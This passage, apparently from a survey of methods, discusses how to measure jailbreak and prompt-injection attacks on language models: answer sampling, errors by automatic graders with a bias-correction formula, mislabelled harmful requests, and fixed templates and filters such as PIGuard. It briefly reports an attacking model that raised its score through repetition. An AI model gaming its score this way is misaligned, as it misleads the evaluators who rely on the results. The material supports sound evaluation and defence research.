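so the number of answers alone could explain the gap. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B and found that 83% succeeded at least once in 50 answers, at an unusually high temperature. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, though with a different grader.

The number of answers should match the number of attempts the claim allows, as with worst-of-N scoring of image defences. The report should also give the temperature and the result for unaltered requests using the same number of answers.

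### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

For prompt injections, a program can often check the outcome directly. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the target tool with almost exactly the right details. Such checks can still fail, and Nasr and colleagues needed human judges to settle some appeals in their competition.

Jailbreaks are harder to score. The simplest grader counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this grader with a language model that follows a scoring guide. An attack based on translation succeeded 96.0% of the time under the first grader and 2.7% under the second, which moved it from first to last among eight attacks. The researchers read 50 of the final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

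Language-model graders can also err in the other direction, by missing harmful compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. One small grader found no harmful compliance, although the reference grader found 128 cases. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the answers, because most were refusals. A grader that labelled every answer a refusal would have agreed with the reference grader on 71.6%.

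Overall agreement can therefore be high even when a grader misses every successful attack. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers the grader put in each class, which takes no extra work and would have revealed this grader's failure. On a smaller sample, human labellers found considerably more compliance than the reference grader did, so its labels were not ground truth either.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic graders with 6,642 human labels and finds them close to chance on answers produced under attack. The human labels cover only answers that a first grader had flagged as harmful, so the result applies only to flagged answers and cannot show how many harmful answers that grader missed. It still matters for attacks that generate many answers and keep the one a grader scores highest. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest reported success rate but the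 lowest after correction for false positives. Using panels of graders did not fix this, because the graders often made the same errors. Requiring several flagged answers per request, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the bias when each request gets one answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported success}]=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

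Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. With $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$, the first system scores 46%. With $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$, the second scores 60%. Their scores differ only because the grader makes different errors on them.

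If an evaluator estimates $t$ and $f$ from human labels, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{reported success}-f}{t-f}$$

The labelled sample must include answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged, and each system and attack needs its own estimates. Sampling many answers per request greatly increases the chance of at least one false positive. With $f=0.01$, independent errors and 50 answers per request, a grader would report 39% success against a model that never complied.

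An attacking model trained on a score can also learn to exploit that score. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their model learned to raise its score through repetition, which showed nothing useful about the defence. They checked all their attacks by hand for this reason.

The requests used to test a defence also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some widely used "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on dating apps. In one category of ten requests, only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test, so answering the other nine is not evidence that a defence failed.

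### The case for fixed tests and filters

Fixed tests are still worth running because they take few resources. He and colleagues limited their adaptive attacks to 40 cases because running them on all 420 would have taken too many resources. The agent swarm could make up to 32,000 queries across its 100 scenarios, whereas one fixed template would need 100. A developer can run such a template after every change to a model or prompt and learn within minutes whether an old weakness has returned.

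Testing a defence against a set of published attacks can reveal weaknesses, but passing the test doesn't show that the defence is robust. If a published attack succeeds, there is no need to try a more sophisticated one. The set should include attacks that succeeded against earlier versions of the same system. The developer should keep some of these attacks out of training, since otherwise the test may only measure whether the model remembers attacks it has already seen.

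Filters can also stop people who copy attacks from the internet. PIGuard cut the success of the fixed template against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. PromptGuard cut it only to 26%, but the agent still completed 72% of its tasks, compared with 39% under PIGuard. An operator who mainly expects copied attacks might therefore want PIGuard's protection with far fewer false alarms. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small gains against stronger attacks if they were adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.
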